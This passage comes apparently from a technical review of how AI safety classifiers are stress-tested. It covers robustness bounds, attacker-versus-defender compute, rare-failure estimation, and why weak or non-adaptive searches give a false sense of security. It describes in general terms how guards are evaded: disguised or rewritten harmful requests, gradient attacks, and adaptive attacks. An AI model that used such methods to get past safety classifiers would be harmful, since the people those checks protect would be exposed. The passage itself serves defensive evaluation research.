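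One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors, an average of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this closeness doesn't depend on the type of classifier. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

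$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions the formula gives these limits:

| Error rate | Greatest average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 |

Making the error set a million times smaller moves it only about two and a half times further from ordinary inputs. Adversarial training could therefore greatly reduce the failure rate without much increasing how far an attacker has to alter an ordinary input.

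The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect classifier, and a simpler network trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points made no errors. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the same kind of network with parameters that made no errors and trained it in the ordinary way, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps their search could find errors again. So training that only lowers average loss can bring errors back after they have been removed.

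The theorem also assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, which isn't true of real images. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial error set that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. These errors were much closer than the geometry required, so better training could move them away without reducing the error rate.

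Later work also weakens the case for an unavoidable limit. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates the geometric effect on real datasets and concludes that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the standard argument can't give a realistic limit because it ignores the labels. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist when the data occupy a small enough part of the space, but offers no general method for finding them.

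Distance is also hard to define for text, since rewriting every word of a harmful request can leave it just as harmful. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to determine how close the failures of a particular guard must be.

### Guarantees from distributionally robust training

An attack that succeeds shows that the worst case is at least that bad. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derive a limit in the other direction. They let an attacker change the training examples but charge it for each change. For an example $z_0$, the attacker looks for the version $z$ that maximises

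$$\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0),$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, $c$ is the cost of the change and $\gamma$ sets the price. The learner then trains on the changed examples.

Let $\phi_\gamma$ be the attacker's best result on an example. Suppose real traffic differs from ordinary traffic by changes that cost at most $\rho$ on average. With high probability, the average loss on any such traffic is at most

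$$\gamma\rho + \text{the average of } \phi_\gamma \text{ on the training data} + \text{a sampling error}.$$

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. This bound covers traffic that nobody has tested, unlike the result of an attack.

A bound on the average loss also limits misses. With a threshold of 0.05, every miss has a loss above $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. If the average loss on harmful cases is guaranteed to stay below 0.03, at most about 1% of them can be misses, because with a larger share, the misses alone would push the average over that limit.

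$F$ can still contain failures under the guarantee, which covers only traffic within the budget. With $\rho = 0.01$, every input can change at a cost of 0.01, or 1% of inputs can change at a cost of 1. Traffic made up entirely of carefully built attacks could easily exceed that budget.

The method also needs a loss that varies smoothly with the input and a penalty high enough to keep the changes small. Otherwise the program is not guaranteed to find the attacker's best move. The smoothness requirement rules out guarantees for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a sharp corner. When the permitted changes are large, the method has no special guarantee, and in tests it did worse than other forms of adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues warn that the bounds may be too loose for security-critical use.

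This approach is difficult to apply to text safety classifiers because sentences don't vary continuously, and rewriting a request as a scene from a play changes nearly every word. An edit budget large enough to include that rewrite would probably make the guarantee useless.

### What attack and defence cost

If developers can't show that $F$ is empty, they can still try to make failures take too much computing power to find. Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power attackers and defenders needed, using the text classifiers described in the section on retraining.

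Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. With enough rounds, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size. It also took little compute compared with pretraining. On spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute had succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

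The choice of attack in training also mattered. Training on random strings took little compute but did not protect much against strings chosen with gradients. It reduced the gradient attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to just under 75%, and it helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned a simple trick for spotting odd endings.

Attackers can also spend more. The results roughly follow

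$$\frac{p}{1-p} = B\kappa^a,$$

where $p$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, and $a$ and $B$ depend on the classifier. While success is rare, doubling the compute multiplies the success rate by about $2^a$. Adversarial training made the attacks more expensive, but more compute kept improving them.

Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. At every model size, this amount grew more slowly than the compute the defender used for adversarial training. They don't give figures for how much more slowly. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The defender's position was even worse when the attacker used a method that was not part of training.

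This comparison is about growth rates in compute, not totals. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for each new input. For the same amount of defence compute, larger models also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but only at model sizes beyond those they tested.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence (95% interval 2.6 to 6 times). For the models in this analysis, pretraining compute grows in proportion to size, so defence takes up a smaller share of total compute as models get larger.

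Extending that trend to much larger guards would be risky, because the training recipe varied with model size and the data cover only one kind of robustness. Canale also proves that if the cost is a sum of several power laws, measurements on small models will underestimate how fast it grows for large ones. The fastest-growing term can be negligible at first but eventually dominate.

Attackers can also switch methods. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate against chatbots of different sizes from the same family. The table gives the results in trillions of operations.

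| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20 | 400 | 20-fold |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made disguises | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

Ready-made disguises take about a seventeenth as much compute as gradient search against the larger chatbot, so the 20-fold increase in difficulty measured with gradient search alone overstates how much harder that chatbot is to attack. The totals also include the judge that checks each reply. The judge uses about the same compute whatever the chatbot's size, so the totals understate the increase for attacks that need less compute. These chatbots had no separate guard, but the same reasoning applies to a safety classifier, because the compute needed to find its failures depends on the least demanding attack that works.

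Computing power may not be the main expense for developers either. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, which describes an earlier version of Howe's experiments, notes that larger models have the clearest advantage when finding failures is the bottleneck, as it is with human red-teamers. If a small classifier needs 3,000 failures to reach some level of robustness and a large one needs 1,000, the large one saves \$16,000 at \$8 per failure, roughly what Redwood paid when its contractors attacked the baseline with the tool. Developers must weigh that saving against the extra cost of training the larger model and running it on every exchange.

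## Estimating how many failures remain

Developers can rarely show that the failure region $F$ is empty, so after the last round they need an estimate of what remains. The simplest way is to draw cases at random from ordinary use, have someone label them, and count the harmful ones the classifier accepted.

### The 3/n bound

If the failure rate is $r$, the chance of finding no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$, or about $e^{-nr}$. This falls to 5% when $nr = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If the rate were above $3/n$, developers would find no failures less than 5% of the time, so those who find none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most $3/n$.

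| Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Labelling time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25 million hours |

Finding no failures in a sample of 100,000 cases only rules out failure rates above 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 30 failures, and 100,000 independent tries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At the same rate, that would mean 75,000 failures a day.

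If the sample contains one failure, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to $6.3/n$.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests a way to test ordinary software with fewer cases. Testers first prove that the program can't fail on most of its inputs, then sample only from the rest. If the rest is a tenth of all inputs, they need a tenth as many cases. Nobody can prove this about a neural network that takes free text as input, but the method could help where a system mostly gives fixed replies that people have already checked.

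The bound also depends on the labeller recognising every failure. If the labeller catches only 69% of them, as the automated grader did in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the bound becomes $3/(0.69n)$, or about $4.3/n$. False alarms also add work, because a 1% false-alarm rate over three million harmless cases leaves 30,000 to recheck.

Each round also needs a fresh sample, because the bound doesn't apply to cases the classifier has trained on.

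Showing that retraining has lowered an already low failure rate takes even more test cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, is 77% as likely to find no failures at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a result with no failures hardly helps to decide between them. For such a result to favour the lower rate by ten to one, the test would need about 4,600 prompts. To distinguish a rate of one in a million from half that rate by the same standard, it would need 4.6 million.

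If failures turn up, developers can compare the old and new classifiers' failure counts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved, they need enough cases to expect about 47 failures from the old classifier. Redwood's baseline missed two injuries in about 100,000 snippets, so this comparison would have taken about 2.4 million snippets per classifier, or fewer if both classifiers scored the same snippets.

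### What an unsuccessful search bounds

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker whose tries are independent draws from a distribution $q$. If $n$ tries all fail, then the attacker's chance of success per try, $q(F)$, is at most $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 10,000 failed tries, that bound is 3 in 10,000.

That bound holds only for this attacker, this version of the classifier and this labelling rule. It doesn't limit the failure rate $P(F)$ or the size of $F$, since this attacker may never try the kinds of input on which the classifier fails.

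Developers can convert the result into a bound on the failure rate only if they know how badly the attacker neglects ordinary cases. If $q$ gives every case at least $1/M$ of its ordinary probability, then

$$P(F) \le M\,q(F) \le \frac{3M}{n}.$$

When half of the tries are random draws from ordinary use, $M$ is at most 2 and the bound is $6/n$, which is no better than the bound from the random half alone. For a human attacker, $M$ is unknown and may be infinite.

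Real attack attempts are also seldom independent, since many are rewordings of one idea, so it is safer to count campaigns than individual attempts. If 20 comparable attackers work separately and all fail, another attacker of the same kind still has up to a 14% chance of success. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same limit for an unrelated test that found no errors in 20 components. The paper presents this limit as a bound under its own sampling conditions, not as proof that there are no errors.

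A failed campaign is more reassuring when such campaigns fail much less often against unsafe classifiers than against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the success rate against acceptable systems were 85% instead, a failure would lower the odds by only a third.

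### Importance sampling

A search finds failures faster than random sampling, but its success rate isn't the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ the probability that the search draws it. Let $1_F(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is in $F$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P(F) = \sum_x p(x)\,1_F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,1_F(x).$$

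The last sum is an average over draws from $q$. Developers can therefore draw $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$ and compute

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,1_F(x_i).$$

A failure that the search draws 1,000 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose the failures have a total probability of 0.00001 in ordinary use. The search draws from them half the time and keeps their relative frequencies the same. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 draws the developers find about 500 failures and estimate a rate of $500 \times 0.00002/1{,}000 = 0.00001$, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate. Random sampling would need 100 million cases to be as precise.

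Now add another set of failures with a total probability of 0.0001, and suppose $q$ never samples them. The true rate is 0.00011, but the estimate is still 0.00001, one eleventh of the true rate. The standard error is still 3%, and more draws from $q$ would shrink it without correcting the estimate. The formula requires $q(x) > 0$ for every failure that can occur in ordinary use, and the draws can't show whether this is true.

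Giving $q$ a tiny chance of drawing from the missing set hardly helps. If $q$ draws from it once in a million tries, a run of 1,000 draws will miss it 99.9% of the time. In the remaining runs, a single failure from that set has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%. Every individual run is therefore badly wrong, even though the average over all possible runs is exactly right.

Mixing in random draws from ordinary use limits the damage, as Uesato and colleagues recognised when they used their failure predictor this way. If half the draws are random, no weight can exceed 2. But the developers now need about 60,000 draws, instead of the 1,000 that had seemed enough, for a 95% chance of seeing the missing set at least once.

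### Choosing where to sample

For a safety classifier, scores from a different guard model can help choose which cases to label. The classifier's own scores are less useful because they are low for every failure and lowest for its most confident errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) protects against misleading scores by dividing the cases into groups and sampling from each.

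Suppose the other guard flags 1% of the exchanges that the classifier accepted. The developers label 10,000 flagged exchanges and find 20 failures, which contribute 1% × 0.2%, or 0.00002, to the failure rate. They also label 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find none. The $3/n$ bound for that group is 0.0003, fifteen times the contribution from the flagged exchanges. Labelling more flagged exchanges wouldn't lower that bound, so the rest of the budget should go to the unflagged ones.

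*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses scores in a similar way to measure how much content breaks a platform's rules. Its simulation assumes that 0.5% of items break the rules and that a model scores those items 0.8 on average and the others 0.2. The failures left after several rounds of retraining will usually be much rarer, and they may be hard for other models to recognise too.

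### Rare replies to a fixed request

A chatbot's replies vary at random, so it may comply on the thousandth try with a request it refused at first. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each of 313 harmful requests. For $q$ they used an unsafe version of each chatbot, made by shifting its internal activations. They compared the estimates with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies per request. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched these counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

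The comparison left out requests whose 10,000 ordinary replies included no harmful ones, so it couldn't check the smallest estimates. One of these requests had an estimate of 5 in a trillion, but rewording it raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

Angell and colleagues also allowed $q$ to mix the unsafe chatbot's probabilities with the original's at each token, so that $q$ could produce any reply the original could. This keeps the weights finite, but not necessarily small. With an equal mix, the weight of a 100-token reply could be as large as $2^{100}$.

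Liu and colleagues start many replies with the original chatbot instead of building an unsafe one. They pause at intervals and copy the unfinished replies that seem most likely to become harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look risky. They copy these until there are 500 and divide the 10 replies' total weight of 0.01 equally, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. They reduce the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. If five of the risky copies end in harm, they add 0.0001 to the estimate.

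The estimate is correct on average no matter how the researchers decide which replies look risky, but a poor choice makes single runs less reliable. A run that produces no harmful reply still gives an estimate of zero. If the rule for harm changes, developers can relabel the same replies, whereas importance sampling would need a new $q$. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also looks for rare replies, but its experiments measure how readable they are, not whether they cause harm.

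### Estimating without finding a failure

All these methods return zero if they find no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that avoid this. They fed small language models with one, two or four layers random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or computer code. They counted an input as a failure if the model's most likely next token was a particular target.

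The target outputs were chosen to have true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, known from running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs. Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used gradients to find inputs likely to produce the target. One changed the probability of each token separately, which assumes that the tokens' effects add together. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which allows for interactions between tokens.

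Another method split the model's final activations into two parts and treated them as independent. Suppose a failure needs two signals, one in each part, to be strong at once, and each is strong on one input in 1,000. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, each signal is strong about ten times, but probably never on the same input. Pairing every value of one signal with every value of the other gives 100 million combinations. Both signals are strong in about 100 of these, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

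This estimate is right if the signals are independent. If they are strong together 20 times as often as chance would predict, the true rate is 20 in a million. The sample would still contain no failures 82% of the time, so it would probably not reveal the error.

The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The table gives the average squared errors as the typical factor by which the estimates were too high or too low.

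| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Two parts treated as independent | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Even these errors make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates of other targets, which real developers wouldn't know. Taking more samples helped the method that assumes independence, but only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so the assumption itself was the main problem.

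They remain interested in such methods because some failures may be impossible to find by search. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. It is easy to estimate the chance that a random input produces a particular string, but infeasible to find such an input.

Better estimates could also change how developers retrain. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means training it on the failures found, which is ordinary adversarial training. Developers could lower an estimate based on activations without finding any failures, but the model might learn to make the estimate wrong instead of becoming safer. Using this method on a safety classifier would also require a realistic distribution of harmful inputs, because the activations show whether the classifier accepts an input but not whether the input is harmful.

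Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without adjusting the estimates. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often gave zero, while the method that assumes independence overestimated the rate. Their method approaches the failure in stages. If 10% of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimated rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

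This method assumes that the activations follow a curve fitted to a sample. Its estimates were less biased overall but varied more in accuracy from target to target. On strings of hexadecimal characters, some were far too low because the curve didn't fit the extremes.

The best method depends on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. The staged method generally did best when both errors counted about equally. The loss that Wu and Hilton used penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high. Under that loss, the method that assumes independence beat the staged one because it tends to overestimate. Penalising underestimates more heavily seems right for a safety report.

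### Forecasts from the worst cases in a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability $\pi$ that each test request gets a harmful reply. They use the ten highest probabilities to forecast $\pi$ for the worst request in a much larger set. They assume that $-\ln(-\ln \pi)$ for the worst request rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests therefore multiplies the worst request's $-\ln \pi$ by the same factor, which is 0.75 in this invented example.

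| Number of requests | Probability of harm for the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The method was tested on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off.

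Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other harmful reply. A smaller test counted any reply containing a telltale keyword, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the ten worst test requests already show the pattern that more extreme ones follow. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a code that works 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 would have a 98% chance of containing no such request, and in that case the forecast for 100,000 requests would stay at 2.1%. But 100,000 real requests would have an 86% chance of including at least one.

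Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful reply instead of the chance of the fixed sentence. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risk in the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the set contained 25 versions of each original request and they split it at random, so most original requests would have had versions in both parts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasts to AI agents and fine-tunes the agents so that results on a few tasks better predict the worst result on many. It also warns that importance sampling could be dangerous if an agent's actions have real effects, because the method works by causing failures during testing. This is less of a concern for a text classifier, since developers can keep the harmful text from reaching anyone.

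### What a report should state

A report on a classifier should start with the bound from random sampling, which requires the fewest assumptions. It should give search results separately, since they measure something else. The entries in this example are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 7, threshold 0.3, blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges |
| Definition of failure | Harmful under the June rule, and accepted by the classifier |
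| Random sample | 300,000 exchanges from June, none used in training, no failures found |
| Labeller | Caught 90% of known failures in a separate check |
| Failure rate | At most 1.1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence |
| Failures in use | Up to 11 a day at a million exchanges a day |
| Search | 20 separate 40-hour campaigns by attackers who saw scores but not weights; all failed, so a similar campaign has at most a 14% chance |
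| Importance sampling | Estimate of 2 in a million; half the draws were random; source of the other half and largest weight given |
| Forecast | Method, assumptions and its error in tests where the true rate was known |

The importance-sampling estimate in this example is about a fifth of the random-sampling bound. Both can be correct, but failures that the search can't reach could account for the difference. Operators should plan for up to 11 failures a day unless they have independent evidence that the search covers every important kind of failure.

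Kaur recommends calculating before a test what developers could claim if they found no failures. If they need to rule out a failure rate of one in a million but can label only 300,000 cases, random sampling won't be enough. The report should also include the date of the sample, because the bound applies to traffic like that in the sample. A new classifier, threshold or group of users requires a new sample.

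## When a search misses failures that exist

If twenty attack campaigns all fail, the classifier may have few failures left, or the attackers may have missed the ones it has. Researchers have a long record of judging image classifiers robust when the search for failures was weak, so most of the evidence in this section comes from studies of image classifiers.

### Searches that are too weak or too short

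An attacker who needs 1,000 tries on average and stops after 100 will find nothing about nine times in ten. A longer search fixes that, but doesn't help much if the method is poor. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a way to make image classifiers harder to fool. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compared three attacks on the same classifier with this defense. The classifier got 32% of images right under the attack from the original evaluation, 8% under a stronger attack and 0.7% under a third.

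In their 2018 paper on weak attacks, Uesato and colleagues gave this gap a name. The risk that a real attack measures is only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, as the first section explained. They call the difference the classifier's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{obscurity} = \text{true adversarial risk} - \text{measured risk}.$$

If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the 2019 defence had a risk of 68% as measured by the original attack, but its true risk was at least 99%. The difference, its obscurity to that attack, was therefore at least 31 percentage points.

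Obscurity matters even more during training. Training against one fixed attack minimises the measured risk, which can fall either because the true risk falls or because the obscurity rises. Suppose the true risk is 40%, and retraining cuts the measured risk from 30% to 5%. The true risk may have fallen to 7%, or it may still be 40%, and the training loss is the same either way.

### The defences they retested

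Uesato and colleagues suspected that several published defences had mostly made failures harder to find rather than removing them. They attacked the defended classifiers again, often with a gradient-free search, which changes the image slightly in random directions and compares the classifier's scores. The table shows the share of attacked images that each classifier still got right. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

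| Defence | Images | Original type of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the image towards ones that a generative model rates as likely | CIFAR10 | 75% | Under 10% |
| Compressing the image | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 36% | Under 1% |
| Removing the attack with a second network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR10 | 47% | 51% |

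Four of the five defences lost nearly all their measured robustness, but adversarial training kept its robustness. The gradient-free search did slightly worse against adversarial training than the original gradient attack had, and it fooled the classifier on only 0.2% of the images where the gradient attack had failed. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", since a third kind of attack might do better than both.

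### A flat score with a sudden drop

Gradient attacks depend on the slope of the classifier's score, and the slope can be useless even when failures are nearby. Suppose an attacker can disguise a harmful request to any degree $x$ from 0 to 1, and a classifier blocks the request when the score is 0.5 or more. Two classifiers accept the request only when $x$ is between 0.70 and 0.75, so they have the same failure region.

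The first classifier's score falls steadily from 0.9 at $x=0$ to 0.5 at $x=0.70$, then dips a little further. A gradient attacker starting at $x=0$ follows the slope down and finds the gap. The second classifier scores 0.9 everywhere except in the gap, where the score drops suddenly to 0.1. Its slope at $x=0$ is zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow and stays there. If the flat part tilted slightly upwards, following the slope down would take the attacker away from the gap.

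An attacker who ignores the slope finds the gap easily. Checking points 0.04 apart always finds it within 25 queries, and 100 random guesses find it 99.4% of the time. But random guessing works well here only because the attacker has a single number to vary. If ten features of the request each had to fall in a gap of the same width, a random guess would succeed about once in ten trillion tries.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences spoil the gradient. Some include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it., and others use a calculation so long that the gradient shrinks almost to nothing or becomes enormous. Of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues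 broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each defence's stated limits on edits. The other two defences used adversarial training.

A safety classifier can have the same problem without anyone intending it. The reasoning guard in the first section gave almost no scores other than zero or one, so a search that relies on small changes in the score would have almost no changes to follow.

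### Training that weakens its own attack

Adversarial training can also produce misleading gradients if the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an ImageNet classifier trained against a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and assumes the loss keeps rising in a straight line. This training can teach the classifier to label the changed images correctly, but it can also make the loss curve sharply near each image, so that the straight-line estimate is wrong and the attack produces harmless changes.

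Tramèr and colleagues found the sharp bends by comparing the one-step attack with a multi-step attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. They also used attacks computed on other networks.

| Network under attack | Errors, attack computed on the network itself | Errors, attack borrowed from an undefended network |
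|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% |

An attacker who can see a network's weights should cause more errors than one who borrows attacks from elsewhere. Against the adversarially trained network, the borrowed attacks caused more errors, so the direct attack was missing failures. The 26.6% error rate under the direct attack had made the network look safer than it was.

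The change can happen suddenly. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against the one-step attack used in training jumped at around the 13th pass through the data, on both training and test images, just as accuracy against a multi-step attack collapsed. Developers who tested only with the training attack would have mistaken this for a major improvement.

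*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few of the attack's changes begin to lower the classifier's loss instead of raising it. These changes are a warning sign that developers can count during training with little extra computation.

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by also training on attacks computed on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients, so it has to classify the images correctly. They also proved a guarantee that covers future attackers only if those attackers are, on average, not much stronger than the ones used in training. For a text classifier, the equivalent would be to mix in attacks written against other companies' safety classifiers.

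### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) shows how large an illusory gain can be. The researchers trained image classifiers by rewarding them for guessing labels correctly, with half of the guesses made at random. They also trained ordinary classifiers and added adversarial training to both kinds. The table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR10 images. The attack settings differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

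| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarially trained | Reinforcement learning, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Random search, no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Attacks computed on the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

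Reinforcement learning seems to raise accuracy elevenfold when the classifier is tested with the gradient attack. The gain almost disappears under the gradient-free search, and transferred attacks work nearly as well as they do on the ordinary classifier. Most of the failures therefore remain, but the gradient attack can no longer find them.

Zou and colleagues traced the attack step by step to see why. Successive gradients from the ordinary classifier pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). For the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out, and the gradients were about a sixth as large.

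In the last column, reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training beat adversarial training alone under every attack in the table, including the one that does not use gradients. This part of the gain may be real, but Zou and colleagues did not try an attack designed for classifiers trained this way, which they acknowledge might reveal more failures. They tested only convolutional image networks and leave open whether the effect extends to transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

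### Few styles and familiar tests

An attacker that uses only a few kinds of disguise can miss most failures, even if its gradients are good or it doesn't need any. This happens after the attacker collapse described in the section on repeated rounds.

*Active Attacks* (2025) gives some idea of how many failures a narrow attacker misses. The paper reports fine-tuning chatbots to refuse the prompts that several automated attackers had found, then testing them with a more varied attacker. In most cases, more than 30% of the varied attacker's prompts still got through. Chatbots trained on the varied attacker's prompts blocked the other attackers. Testing each chatbot only with the attacker used to train it would not have revealed this difference.

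Tests have the same weakness if they resemble the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, some from public test sets and others new. The largest Qwen3Guard model had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones. These figures imply that about one prompt in ten was new, so the drop had little effect on the overall score.

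The study suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder. But another guard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, scored only 6.5 points lower on them, so general difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Attacks not designed for the defence

Even a strong, long and varied search can miss failures if nobody adapts it to the defence. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags an image as an attack if a generative model assigns it a low likelihood. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 99.7% of attacks designed only to fool the image classifier it protected. When they changed the attack to also raise that likelihood, the detector caught none.

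Having many attackers doesn't make up for this. The defence in their table that uses a second network to remove attacks had won a public contest against more than 100 attackers, who had no access to it and didn't know which defence they faced. Someone who could compute gradients through both networks together reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly found that most of the recent language model defences it tested had looked strong in their original evaluations but failed against attackers who adapted to them. Anyone who claims that a safety classifier resists attack should therefore state what the attackers knew about the system and whether they adapted their attacks to it.

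### Checks on a search

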